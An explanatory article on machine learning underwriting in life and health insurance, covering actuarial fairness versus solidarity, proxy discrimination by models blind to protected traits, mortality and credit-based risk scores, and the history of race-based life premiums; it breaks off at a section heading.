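# Acceptable objectives for machine learning underwriting in health and life insurance

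## How insurers price health and life risks, and how a model learns a forbidden trait

Insurance lets people exchange the risk of a large loss for a small, certain payment, the premium. A life insurer pays an agreed sum when a policyholder dies, and a health insurer pays for a policyholder's treatment. People differ in how likely they are to die soon or fall ill, so an insurer that is free to choose its customers has to decide whom to cover and at what price, which is called underwriting. For most of the industry's history, underwriters used medical papers and rating manuals. Insurers now also use statistical models, some of which draw on data from outside the application, such as credit history, purchases or readings from a wearable device.

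Laws in many places bar insurers from using certain traits, such as sex, race and genetic test results. Even after an insurer deletes such a trait from the data, a model can infer much of it from the data that remain, and its prices then vary with the trait. How much this matters depends on what a premium should reflect, which people disputed long before machine learning.

### From application to premium

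Life insurance is the clearest example of underwriting, because many countries restrict medical underwriting in health insurance. The applicant first fills in a form about their medical history and way of life. Most policies then require a medical examination, which may include height, weight, blood pressure, and blood and urine samples, according to Protective's *What are life insurance rate classes?* The insurer may then check the answers against outside databases, such as the prescription records mentioned in Fidelity Life's *How life insurance underwriting works*. An underwriter uses this information to estimate how long the applicant will live. At the American insurer Guardian Life, the process can take from a day to six weeks, and larger policies generally get a closer look.

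The underwriter then places the applicant in a risk class, whose members pay the same rate at the same age. Thrivent's *How life insurance underwriting works* lists classes from excellent health through "preferred" and "standard" to "substandard", where the insurer charges much more or refuses coverage, with separate classes for tobacco users. Insurers have added classes over time. A Society of Actuaries task force reported in the 1990s that substandard classes dated back more than a hundred years, distinctions by sex to the 1940s and the split between smokers and non-smokers to the 1970s.

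An insurer sets each person's premium according to their risk class. Suppose it expects 2 of every 1,000 people in a class to die in the coming year, and each policy pays $100,000. Expected claims are then $200 a person. The insurer adds a margin for expenses and profit, called the loading, and charges perhaps $250. Contracts usually run for many years, so the insurer applies the same logic to the chance of death in each year and allows for interest.

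American health insurers followed a similar routine where the law let them. In a 1988 federal survey, nearly all insurers refused people with AIDS, and 86% of commercial insurers screened applicants for HIV. *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (Daniels, 1990) reports the survey and treats the practice as a test case for underwriting in general.

An insurer can also sell simplified policies, which require a few answers and no medical examination. Corebridge Financial's *Behind the scenes of life insurance underwriting* warns that these policies may cost more and cover less, since the insurer has little information for predicting risk. A model that predicts mortality from records already on file is therefore commercially appealing, because it lets the insurer skip the examination and keep most of the predictive accuracy.

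### What an objective consists of

Before a model can take over any of these steps, someone has to specify what it should achieve. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, separates the characteristics that go into a system, the outcome it tries to predict, the prediction, and the rule that turns the prediction into a decision. For underwriting, it helps to add the error measure and the constraints. The data don't determine any of these parts, so someone has to choose each one.

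The target is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. A life insurer could use death within ten years, the amount it paid in claims, or the class that a human underwriter assigned to past applicants, and each choice produces a different model. A model trained on past underwriting decisions learns to imitate the underwriters, including their mistakes. Training on health claims teaches a model who received expensive care, and those people may not have been the sickest.

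The inputs are the variables the model may use. Restricting them is the usual way to keep out a protected trait, a characteristic the law bars as a ground for treating people differently.

The error measure determines how much each mistake counts. A model that minimises the average squared error learns the mean claim for each kind of person, while one that minimises the average absolute error learns the median. In the life class above, 998 people in 1,000 claim nothing, so the median claim is zero, and a model trained on absolute error would price the cover at zero.

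Constraints are conditions that the prices must meet, even if meeting them makes the prices less accurate. For example, a constraint might require premium income to cover claims, or limit the difference between two groups' average prices.

Finally, the insurer applies a decision rule. The simplest is a single cut-off, where the insurer accepts everyone below a certain predicted risk and refuses the rest. Two insurers with identical models but different cut-offs will insure different people. Pricing rules have more parts. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) breaks a tariff, an insurer's schedule of prices, into sorting people into classes, averaging predicted costs within each class, and any transfers by which some classes pay extra so that others pay less. An insurer can therefore change who pays what without changing its risk model.

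### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

What should all these choices aim at? The economist Kenneth Arrow gave one standard in 1963, in a paper on uncertainty and medical care. If a person's medical costs are a random variable with mean m, an insurer that offers cover on an "actuarially fair" basis charges m. A risk-averse person will prefer that payment to the gamble. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, write the same premium as

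μ(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the expected claim cost Y of a person whose known characteristics X have the value x. The known characteristics matter. With only age in X, everyone aged 50 has the same fair premium. Add smoking, and the fair premium for a 50-year-old splits in two, though nobody's health has changed.

Arrow used "fair" in a technical sense, borrowed from fair bets. Insurers' advocates later gave the word moral force. In a 1987 defence of HIV testing that Daniels quotes, Clifford and Iuculano argued that insurers have a responsibility to set each policyholder's premium according to that person's risk. In their view, covering people at high risk of AIDS at ordinary prices is unfair to people at low risk, who pay for it.

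Daniels replies that this argument confuses an accurate premium with a just one. An accurate premium is just only if people are entitled to profit from any difference between them, including luck in their health. Hardly anyone accepts this in general, since most people think that neither race nor sex should bring an economic advantage, even where a market would pay for it. Daniels adds that if justice required premiums to match risk, insurers would have a duty to seek out every fact that bears on risk. They collect only what is profitable to collect, so a healthy person's "right" to a low premium depends on the price of a test. Daniels holds that society owes people access to health care because illness narrows their opportunities, and that low-risk people should therefore help pay for the care of high-risk people.

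That sharing is solidarity. Its best-known British advocate, William Beveridge, planned the country's post-war social insurance in a 1942 report. Beveridge's *The Nature of Social Insurance* describes how opinion had moved over thirty years from adjusting premiums to risk towards pooling risks in compulsory schemes. Unemployment was the clearest case. The argument was that an industry has little control over how many of its workers lose their jobs, and that industries depend on one another, so those with stable employment should help to pay for those without it.

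Beveridge was writing about compulsory insurance, whereas equal premiums in a voluntary market invite adverse selection. Suppose five people have expected health costs for the year of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and each would pay up to 25% more than their own expected cost for full cover. An insurer that charges them all the same premium must charge $3,000 to break even. The people with expected costs of $1,000 and $2,000 decline, because they would pay at most $1,250 and $2,500. The remaining three cost $4,000 on average, so the insurer raises the premium to $4,000. The person with an expected cost of $3,000 would pay at most $3,750 and also leaves. The last two cost $4,500 on average and are both willing to pay that, so the premium settles at $4,500 and three of the five are uninsured, although all three would have bought cover at a price close to their own expected cost.

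Competition speeds this up. As Arrow pointed out, a rival can attract the healthy with lower premiums, leaving the equal-price plan with everyone else. If cover is compulsory, all five people pay $3,000 and the pool breaks even. Adverse selection is therefore a strong argument against equal prices where people know their own risk and can decline cover, and a weak one elsewhere. Arrow also noted a benefit of equal premiums that the standard account leaves out. Over a lifetime, they insure people against a decline in health that would put them in a worse risk class.

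A more recent objection to solidarity applies even if nobody leaves the pool. Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, argues that equal premiums are less egalitarian than risk-based ones if we count what people gain from insurance instead of what they pay. In one example, Charles has a genetic disease and expects $5,000 of costs, while David expects $3,500. Each would pay up to 25% more than his expected costs for cover. At an equal price of $4,250, both buy, but Charles pays $2,000 less than his limit and David only $125 less. At prices that match their risks, Charles gains $1,250 and David $875.

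The arithmetic is right, but it starts from the moment of purchase. Before either buys insurance, Charles already expects to be $1,500 a year worse off than David, and risk-based pricing does not change that gap. Pantin accepts that society may owe people like Charles compensation but wants it to come from outside insurance regulation. Daniels had already noted that where the state covers people whom private insurers reject, low-risk people pay for them through taxes, so risk-based premiums mostly change how that subsidy is collected. The two therefore disagree mainly where no such compensation exists, because there an accurate premium leaves Charles to pay the extra cost himself.

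An insurer or a legislature can choose a position between purely actuarial and purely solidary pricing. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) defines a family of premiums between the two, with a parameter α that sets the position and a guarantee that the insurer stays solvent. An optimiser can find the best prices for any α, but someone else has to choose α.

### What "unfair discrimination" means to an American insurer

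US states do most insurance regulation, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state regulators, drafts model laws for them to adopt. The NAIC's *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2021) forbids "unfair discrimination" in life insurance rates between people "of the same class and equal expectation of life". For health insurance the corresponding phrase is "essentially the same hazard". In this traditional sense, an insurer discriminates unfairly when it charges different prices for equal risks, but it may charge different prices for different risks. The rule is therefore close to a statutory form of actuarial fairness, and Clifford and Iuculano cited it as such.

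A separate clause of the model act prohibits insurers from refusing to cover a person, or limiting the amount of cover, because of sex, marital status, race, religion or national origin, but it does not mention rates. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice under the act only if the insurer acted flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or committed violations often enough to indicate a general business practice.

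Civil rights law, which developed around jobs and housing, has two other concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Under disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful even without that motive if it disproportionately harms a protected group and either the institution cannot justify it or a less harmful rule would have served as well.

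Unfair discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact can give different results in ordinary cases. Suppose a life insurer puts applicants with poor credit histories in a worse class, poor credit is more common in one racial group, and poor credit does predict earlier death. This is not unfair discrimination in the traditional sense, because the risks differ, and it is not disparate treatment unless the insurer adopted credit history because of race. Under a disparate impact rule, however, the insurer would have to defend the practice. Now suppose the insurer charges two equally healthy men of the same race different premiums because one of them bargained harder. That breaks the insurance rule but not the civil rights rules.

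Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014) open *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* by remarking that insurers are "in the business of discrimination". The familiar justification is that discrimination lets them match premiums to risk and reward people who reduce it. Pantin recounts that when the three surveyed state law, they were surprised by how rarely states ban insurers outright from using even suspect traits. In *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, Schwarcz (2020) argues for bringing insurance closer to the civil rights model. He writes that practices with a disparate impact may not make insurance markets more efficient and may amount to unintentional proxy discrimination.

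### How a blind model prices the trait anyway

Proxy discrimination without intent sounds odd until one follows the arithmetic. An insurer that may not use a trait D, say race, will normally fit its model to the permitted variables X alone. The result is the blind price, E[Y|X]. By the ordinary rules of probability it equals

E[Y|X] = Σ_d E[Y|X,d] · P(d|X).

The first factor is the expected cost of a person with characteristics X who belongs to group d. The second is the probability that such a person belongs to group d, and the sum runs over all groups. The second factor enters without anyone programming it, because the model predicts the average claim among people who share a value of X, and that average depends on which groups those people belong to.

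In a simple example, groups A and B are equal in size, and a permitted feature X is 0 for half of all people and 1 for the other half. Group B makes up 80% of the people with X = 1 and 20% of those with X = 0.

| Group | X | Share of all people | Expected cost | Blind price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40% | 100 | 120 |
| B | 0 | 10% | 200 | 120 |
| A | 1 | 10% | 200 | 360 |
| B | 1 | 40% | 400 | 360 |

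For X = 0 the blind price is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. For X = 1 it is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 400 = 360. Moving from X = 0 to X = 1 doubles the expected cost within either group but triples the blind price. The excess arises because X is correlated with group membership, and a larger data set would only make the model's estimate of it more precise.

Members of A with X = 1 are overcharged the most. They cost 200 and pay 360, because the model prices them largely as members of B. Members of B with X = 0 also cost 200 but pay 120. On average, members of B pay 312 and cost 360, while members of A pay 168 and cost 120, so A subsidises B even though B pays far more. Proxy discrimination concerns how a price is set, so comparing each group's premiums with its claims can miss it or even suggest the opposite.

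A pricing model learns the protected trait through X only if X carries information about the group and the group still affects expected cost once X is known. If X were so complete a medical record that A and B cost the same at every value of it, the formula would give that common cost and the model would have nothing to infer. If the permitted variables predict the trait perfectly, leaving the trait out makes no practical difference, as Lindholm and colleagues note. Dropping X is a poor solution because everyone would then pay 240, even though X doubles costs in both groups. Another formula keeps X and averages out the protected trait, but it requires the insurer to have data on that trait.

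### Parity between groups

Regulators and researchers often propose judging the prices themselves. Demographic parity holds when prices, or approvals, have the same distribution in every protected group. The blind price fails this test because 80% of group B pay 360, compared with 20% of group A. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses a looser version that compares only average premiums. This is easier to measure, but it would pass a tariff that charges everyone in one group 200 but charges half of the other group 100 and half 300.

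In the example, if the price may depend on X alone, only the single price of 240 satisfies demographic parity. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the general point with smoking, where an insurer under strict parity can no longer charge smokers for the risk if one group smokes more. That may be acceptable to someone who favours solidarity, but for someone who favours actuarial fairness it rules out most of underwriting.

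Conditional demographic parity is the usual compromise. It requires the same distribution of prices only among people with equal legitimate risk factors, so smokers in one group should pay what smokers in the other pay. The result depends on which factors count as legitimate. If X does, the blind price passes, since everyone with X = 1 pays 360 whatever their group. Any price calculated from the approved factors alone will also pass, however much those factors reveal about the trait. The condition can therefore detect an insurer's open use of race or reliance on unapproved variables, but not proxy learning through the approved factors.

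Baumann and Loi prefer a different test for insurance, calibration, which requires that among people who pay the same premium, each group has the same average claims. This test does detect the problem, because among those who pay 360, members of A cost 200 and members of B cost 400. But no price based on X alone can pass it in this example, so the insurer would have to use the forbidden trait to comply.

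The same clash arises with other numbers too. Hansen and colleagues measure how far the mix of protected groups differs from one price class to the next. They prove that, with a limited number of risk levels, there is a smallest difference that still lets everyone pay exactly their own expected cost, and that the insurer reaches it by forming one class per cost level. Here that means a class at 100 with only A in it, a class at 200 that is half A and half B, and a class at 400 with only B. To make the classes more alike, the insurer has to merge some of them, so some people no longer pay their own expected cost.

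They also point out that the groups need not come from the insurer's own customers. A regulator may care about everyone the insurer could sell to. If an insurer has few customers from B and they happen to be unusually healthy, it could pass a parity test on its own customers but fail it on the wider public.

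## Mortality scores in life insurance underwriting

The American life insurer MassMutual uses a machine-learned score to rank applicants by their risk of dying. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (2019), by the company's data scientists Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, describes the score's data, target and cut-offs, and compares it with human underwriters. MassMutual has since added a programme that needs no blood test and uses credit records, and much of the industry has moved in the same direction.

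### How MassMutual built its score

MassMutual's underwriters used to add or subtract points for facts such as cholesterol, build, driving record and family history, mostly considering each fact separately. The total determined the applicant's class.

To build the model, the company collected nearly a million applications from 1999 to 2014 for which it had ordered laboratory tests. It removed those with many missing values, which left 908,000 applications and 15,700 known deaths. Most of the model's almost sixty inputs come from body measurements, blood and urine tests, and a health questionnaire, which a handwriting-recognition firm converted from paper. The company left out prescription histories and driving records, which underwriters also look at, because it had too few old records of either to link them to deaths.

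The target was time until death, and more than 98% of the applicants had no recorded death. Excluding them would greatly overstate mortality, while assuming they all lived long would count years that recent applicants had not yet lived. Survival models count each person only for the years the data cover. Suppose a group starts with 100 people. One dies in the first year, and 20 others then drop out of the data because they applied only a year ago. Of the remaining 79, one dies in the second year. The cumulative hazard, the sum of each year's death rate, is 1/100 + 1/79, or about 0.023. The chance of surviving both years is e^−0.023, or about 98%.

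MassMutual used a random survival forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the applicants by a blood value or an answer on the form, using the split that separates their survival most sharply. The cumulative hazard in each final group is the tree's prediction for its members, and the forest combines the predictions of its trees. Unlike the points system, a tree can capture the danger of two moderate findings occurring together.

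The company then converts the predicted hazard at ten years into a rank from 0 to 100 among people of the same sex, smoking status and five-year age band, where 100 is the lowest risk. A 35-year-old woman and a 55-year-old man who both score 87 can therefore have very different chances of dying. Ranking within each sex also gives men and women the same distribution of scores, so the score meets demographic parity between the sexes. Men and women can still pay different premiums, because insurers usually set the rates for each class by age and sex.

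There is no such adjustment for race. Maier and colleagues deliberately left out ethnicity and geography, and claim only that this "partially mitigates" the risk of unfair outcomes. They report no comparison of scores or offers by race. A model that isn't given race could still infer it from the test results and answers.

An insurer that ranks applicants by mortality score must still decide how many get the best price. MassMutual set its cut-offs so that the share of applicants in each class matched its past offers, because its prices assumed those shares. The model therefore changed which applicants got the best class much more than it changed how many did. After the score places an applicant in a class, thousands of automated rules based on medical and underwriting guidelines can move the applicant to a worse one, and an underwriter can override a rule.

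### The model against the underwriters

Maier and colleagues compared the model with the underwriters on about 650,000 past applications from 2000 to 2014, with some 7,000 deaths. Within each group of applicants with the same year, age band, sex and smoking status, the model had to put exactly as many people in each class as the underwriters had. If the underwriters had put 50 of 100 women aged 35 in the best class, the model put the 50 with the highest scores there.

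After fifteen years, the model's best class had 6% fewer deaths than the underwriters' best class. The best class chosen by a Cox regression, the standard statistical model for survival data, had 8% more deaths than the underwriters' best class, and one chosen at random had 57% more. The underwriters had therefore already achieved most of the possible improvement over random assignment. *Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI*, a later article in *AI Magazine*, puts the model's reduction at 9%.

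The disagreements are more informative than the totals. The table shows mortality among applicants who did not use tobacco, relative to what standard life tables predict. The figures are scaled so that the underwriters' best class as a whole equals 100.

| Model's class | Underwriters: best | Underwriters: second | Underwriters: standard | Underwriters: below standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 84 | 85 | 109 | 177 |
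| Second | 100 | 120 | 143 | 256 |
| Standard | 126 | 143 | 174 | 247 |
| Below standard | 226 | 306 | 340 | 653 |

Applicants whom the underwriters put in the best class but the model would have put below standard had more than twice that class's average mortality. Those whom the model put in the best class but the underwriters put below standard also had high mortality, at 177. The underwriters had evidently noticed risks that the model missed, perhaps in the prescription and driving records it did not have. Applicants whom both put in the best class had the lowest mortality, which is a good reason to keep some human review.

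The replay assumed that every policy stayed in force until death, so it measured how well the model sorts people, not the effect on the insurer's accounts. By 2019 MassMutual was using the system for 90% of applications from people aged 17 to 59 seeking up to $3 million of cover. It was issuing some policies over 25% faster, and applicants offered the best class were over 30% more likely to accept if the model had made the decision.

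### What other targets would teach a model

Death is the obvious target under actuarial fairness because it is the event the insurer pays for, but deaths are rare and take a long time to observe. Half of MassMutual's applicants had been under observation for less than ten years, and the company had to adjust for a fall in the typical applicant's cholesterol over the period. An insurer's own files record only deaths that led to a claim, so they omit deaths among people it refused, people who turned down its offer and people who stopped paying. MassMutual filled this gap with death records from outside sources. An insurer that trained only on its own claims could not learn whether the people it had refused were as risky as it thought.

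Past underwriting decisions are much easier to get than mortality outcomes. Every completed application has a decision within weeks, including refused ones. However, a model trained on these decisions can't do better than the underwriters did, except by being more consistent. In the replay, mortality in the mortality model's best class was 93, with the underwriters' best class set to 100. A perfect imitation of the underwriters would have scored 100 by definition. If the underwriters had been too harsh on some group, the imitation would be too, and an insurer that measured accuracy as agreement with its underwriters would count this as a success.

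Insurers can also train models to predict lapse, which is when a customer stops paying and the policy ends. TransUnion's *CreditVision Life Insurance Product Suite* (2021) describes credit-based lapse scores, sold in South Africa, that insurers can build into rate tables and pricing algorithms. Likely lapsers have lower expected claims, since they can't claim after the policy ends. But early lapses still cost the insurer money, because it has already paid for the sale and the tests. A model trained on lapse learns to identify people who may run out of money, so an insurer that prices on it charges financially insecure people more for a reason unrelated to their health. An insurer can defend this as a way of sharing out expenses, but not as actuarially fair, since actuarial fairness concerns claims.

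Profit would track risk less closely, because it depends on what the customer is willing to pay as well as on claims and expenses. A model trained to predict profit could learn to charge more to people who rarely compare prices. Charging two equally healthy people different prices for that reason would be unfair discrimination in the traditional insurance sense. None of the developers of the scores in this section names profit as a target. Using cost as a target, which is common in health care, caused a well-known failure there.

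### Underwriting without the blood test

MassMutual's 2019 model needed a blood sample, but accelerated underwriting lets applicants who meet certain criteria skip the medical examination and laboratory tests. The first accelerated underwriting programmes appeared in 2012, according to the Society of Actuaries' *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting*.

MassMutual now underwrites applicants both with and without tests, as it explains in *Information about our life insurance and disability income insurance underwriting practices*. Its programme without tests is open to people aged 17 to 50, for up to $3 million of cover. The company draws on medical claims, pharmacy databases and credit information, such as payment history and available credit limits. It still asks for tests if an applicant has too little digital medical history or too few favourable risk factors, and generally if they have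 a condition such as diabetes or heart disease. MassMutual acknowledges that the two methods can put the same person in different classes, and so lead to different premiums.

The reinsurer Gen Re surveyed 30 American life insurers for its *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025). On average, 59% of applications were eligible for accelerated underwriting, up from 42% in 2021. Only 12% could go through without human involvement. The median time to a decision was 7 days with accelerated underwriting and 22 without. Two-thirds of the insurers used automated rules, predictive models or both.

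Earlier figures from state regulators were lower. NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers 179 companies in 2023, fewer than half of which applied AI or machine learning to life insurance. According to a summary on Mondaq, 34% reported using it in underwriting. The difference is probably partly because the regulators did not count fixed rules as AI. Insurers also chose whether to take part in Gen Re's survey, so those that did may be the more advanced ones.

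When insurers skip the tests, some sick people get into good classes. Insurers call the resulting extra mortality slippage, and two-thirds of those that answered a Gen Re survey put it between 6% and 15%. If a class has expected claims of $200 a person, slippage of 10% raises them to $220. Some insurers absorb the difference. Others add it to their prices, so healthier customers unintentionally pay slightly more to cover sicker ones.

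To estimate slippage, 59% of the insurers use random hold-outs, in which randomly chosen applicants who qualify to skip the tests take them anyway. The insurer can then compare the class it would have given each applicant without the tests with the class that full underwriting supports. This takes weeks, whereas waiting for deaths would take years. But it compares the model's results with those of full underwriting, so the model is still evaluated against the old underwriting judgments even when its target is death.

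Electronic health records are the newest common data source. According to Munich Re's *EHRs in Focus*, no insurer in its 2018 survey used them for accelerated underwriting, but 59% did in 2024. Most still received them as documents for a person to read, and a smaller group received summaries. More than 80% planned to make decisions from these records without human review, but fewer than half of those expected to do so within two years.

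The main use of language models in this work is to process documents. The software company Equisoft promotes generative AI as a way to summarise medical records and other long documents for underwriters. Survey evidence of its use in actual decisions is thin and dates from 2024 and 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so insurers probably use them more now. The developer of a mortality score can check it against deaths, but a summary can read well and still omit a finding that would have changed the applicant's class. An insurer would have to test for such omissions directly, for example by having underwriters class the same applicants from the full record and from the summary.

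### Scores from credit and public records

Other firms sell scores that predict death without medical information. They rely on external consumer data, which Colorado now regulates in life insurance. TransUnion built one of the best-known scores, TrueRisk Life, with help from the reinsurer RGA. TransUnion matched Americans who had a credit file in 1998 to federal death records up to 2010. It selected 25 of more than 800 credit attributes. These cover the length of a person's credit history, how much of their available credit they use, how often they apply for more, and debts in collection or bankruptcy. The score runs from 1, the lowest risk, to 100. It does not use income, race, education or card purchases.

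RGA tested the score on 18 million people TransUnion had kept out of the training data. After adjustment for age and sex, the worst-scoring 5% died at more than six times the rate of the best-scoring 5%. Among people who had already passed full medical underwriting, those scoring above 70 died at about 2.6 times the rate of those scoring below 10 in the same risk class. This second result matters more to insurers because it means the score adds information even after a blood test.

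Nobbe, Pickett and Prange (2022), in *TrueRisk® Life Population Study*, disclose that RGA receives a share of TransUnion's fees for the score, which gives the company an interest in the result. They followed people from 1999 to 2020 and found that mortality among the worst-scoring 5% was 4.48 times that of the best-scoring 5%. They suspect that the true gap is larger, because the death records became less complete after 2011 and may miss more deaths among people with bad scores.

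Munich Re's *TrueRisk® Life Score* confirms that the score predicts death in a sample of 16 million people. That sample also came from TransUnion's 1998 files, so the two reinsurers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. RGA's roughly 40 studies of insurers' own customers cover more than 15 million policies and give better support, although RGA has published only summaries of the results.

The LexisNexis Risk Classifier uses public records and driving history as well as credit. In *LexisNexis® Risk Classifier*, Munich Re analysed 8 million people who had shopped for car or home insurance, of whom 187,836 died, and again found that the score separates people with high mortality from those with low mortality. LexisNexis has since released a version with medical data.

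How much these scores add depends on what other data the insurer has. RGA's *Data Solutions* reports that credit data improved scores already built on prescriptions and diagnoses, and that credit and medical scores rank people differently. The actuarial consultancy Milliman (2023) found that broader consumer data, on people's interests, opinions and behaviour, predict death strongly on their own but add only modestly to medical and credit data. Under disparate impact, an insurer with full medical records may therefore find it harder to justify using consumer data than one without them.

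### Proxies for income and race

RGA attributes the link between credit history and mortality to conscientiousness, the personality trait of being careful and self-disciplined. It cites a 2013 study of about 6,000 Americans in which the least conscientious had around 3.2 times the mortality of the most conscientious, or 1.6 times after the researchers controlled for education, health habits and other factors. Conscientiousness is a plausible contributor, but RGA did not measure anyone's personality, and income or early disadvantage could produce a similar pattern.

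Munich Re concludes that TrueRisk Life "is not a proxy for affluence" because it predicts death within every income band. This shows that the score measures more than income, but not that it leaves income out. In Munich Re's figures, people with high estimated incomes get far more of the best scores than people with low ones. TransUnion estimated the incomes from credit data, so real incomes vary within each band, and some of the score's predictive power within a band may still come from income. The LexisNexis score also predicts death at every level of wealth, and its average rises with wealth.

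The evidence on race is less direct, since neither reinsurer reports mortality by race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for White people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. These were VantageScores, which predict missed payments for lenders. TrueRisk Life uses four groups of inputs, only one of which is debts in arrears, so its racial gap could be smaller or larger.

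They also found that income and wealth accounted for at most 10% to 35% of the differences in missed payments between groups, so a credit score measures much more than income. Children who moved to places where people more often repaid their debts became more likely to repay as adults, and this exposure explained at least half of the differences between hometowns. If RGA is right that credit history reflects a disposition, part of that disposition depends on where people grew up, which they did not choose.

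The second condition for proxy discrimination is that race is still related to mortality among people with the same score. The reinsurers' studies cannot be used to test this, because the records TransUnion gave RGA did not include race. An insurer could check by comparing death rates by race at each score, but it would first need to know or estimate its customers' race.

### Do the scores widen access?

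The industry responds that these scores spare people blood tests and delay, and so attract customers whom the old process put off. The scores do speed up underwriting. In Gen Re's survey, 86% of approved applications on the fully automated path ended in a policy, against 63% after full underwriting. However, healthier people are more likely to qualify for the automated path, and they get better prices, so the difference overstates the effect of convenience.

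LexisNexis makes a stronger claim. *Accelerated underwriting analysis shows increased outreach to Black, Hispanic life insurance applicants* (Rupe, 2023) reports the company's finding that the share of Black people among those with good Risk Classifier scores had risen by an average of 53% since 2019, and the share of Hispanic people by 38%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 4% to about 6% would count as 53%. Such a rise could happen because more Black people applied, without any change in how they are scored. To support the claim about access, the score would also need to be compared with the medical examination it replaces, and these figures don't do that.

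LexisNexis had to infer race from surnames and addresses, which can hide a disparity. The company behind VantageScore had estimated race from postcodes and found no racial bias in its credit score. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, but found a gap when they used individual records of race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. They attributed the different results mainly to the postcode estimates. LexisNexis's method also uses surnames and may do better, but its figures still need to be checked against individual records of race.

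Not everyone can benefit from skipping the tests. Of the 17 insurers that told Gen Re what they order before deciding whether an applicant qualifies, eight order credit data and six order prescription histories. Nobbe and colleagues found that over 80% of people with thin credit files, meaning too few accounts for a full picture, had a credit-based score between 91 and 100, the worst band. Their mortality was high even compared with others in that band, so an insurer can defend the score as accurate on average. But a healthy person who has borrowed little still gets the bad score, and has a better chance of a fair price with a blood test.

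## Race and sex as rating factors

Insurers defend credit-based scores by arguing that they predict death. American life insurers once defended higher prices for Black customers in the same way, and their mortality tables did show that Black policyholders died younger. They stopped using race to set prices only after decades of state bans, campaigning and changing opinion. Since 2012, a court judgment has barred insurers in the European Union from using sex to price new policies, although women live longer than men on average.

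### Race-based life premiums

From the 1870s, Prudential, Metropolitan Life (now MetLife) and John Hancock sold "industrial" life insurance to American wage earners. These small policies were meant to pay for a last illness and a funeral, and agents collected premiums of a few cents a week at the door. At first Prudential and Metropolitan charged Black and white customers the same. According to Heen's (2009) legal history, *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates*, Prudential told its agents in March 1881 to cut Black adults' benefits by a third for the same premium, and to raise the weekly premium for Black children to five cents. The cut made each dollar of cover 50% more expensive for Black adults. Metropolitan made the same cut later that year.

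Massachusetts banned race-based life insurance premiums and benefits in 1884, and Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota followed by 1895. The Massachusetts legislators foresaw that insurers might refuse Black applicants instead, so they required any insurer that did so to supply, on request, a doctor's certificate that the refusal rested only on health grounds that would apply equally to a white person. But no state could make insurers solicit Black customers. Most companies told their agents in those states not to, and Prudential stopped doing so everywhere.

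In 1896 Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, published an influential defence of treating Black people as bad risks. He found that their death rates were nearly twice those of white people at most ages, and attributed the gap to inborn racial traits. In his later work on cancer and tuberculosis in the general population, he pointed to social and environmental conditions, an explanation he had not accepted for Black mortality. Poverty would produce the same figures, so his death rates could not show that race was the cause. Under a strict view of actuarial fairness, the cause doesn't matter because the expected claim is the same either way.

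But the companies did not follow their own figures consistently. Heen reports a Metropolitan study of its industrial policyholders from 1911 to 1916. At ages 35 to 44, Black men died at a rate 20% higher than white men, while white men died at a rate over 72% higher than white women. The race gap was larger at younger ages, and at 15 to 24 Black men died at more than twice the rate of white men. Yet the industrial insurers charged white men and white women the same, and did not treat white men as "substandard" risks. If they had aimed only for accuracy, they would have priced by sex as well.

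### How Metropolitan kept the effect after the bans

In 1894, Metropolitan returned to the states with bans. It charged equal premiums but required a full medical examination of every Black applicant. After new mortality tables came out in 1907, it again sold separate "standard" and "substandard" plans. Agents earned no commission for issuing a standard policy to a Black customer, so they had little reason to offer one. New York banned unequal commissions in 1935, and Metropolitan then stopped soliciting Black customers in the state. Black and white holders of the same standard policy paid the same premium, so comparing their premiums would not have revealed the discrimination in who was offered a policy and which policy they were offered.

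Metropolitan abolished its substandard industrial plans in 1948. Deseret News' *A history of bias by MetLife* describes a 1950 company report, disclosed in a later lawsuit, which accepted that poverty might explain the higher death rates among Black people. The report still defended using race as a "simple, inexpensive way" to take bad jobs and low incomes into account. The company used race as a proxy for poverty because it did not want to pay for a detailed evaluation of each applicant.

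In 1960 the company launched two series of ordinary policies, one costing about a third more than the other per $1,000 of cover. Agents had to order a background report on every non-white applicant for the cheaper series, but only on some white applicants. The next year, non-white customers bought more than 16% of the expensive policies and less than 6% of the cheap ones.

New York and New Jersey barred insurers from recording race in 1966. By then Metropolitan had prepared a replacement, "area underwriting". Its researchers mapped cities by housing quality, the share of residents in unskilled jobs and other factors, but not race. They marked 108 neighbourhoods in Manhattan where every application needed a background report, and noted that about three-fifths of the residents were "non-white" or "Puerto Rican". By the early 1970s the company used the method in more than 90 cities. In the lawsuit,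 a vice president testified that the underwriter who received a report then ignored race. That may be true of the last step, but the company had already used applicants' addresses to decide who faced extra scrutiny. Metropolitan did this without a computer model, but regulators today worry about the same substitution of a permitted variable for a forbidden one.

### Why the practice ended

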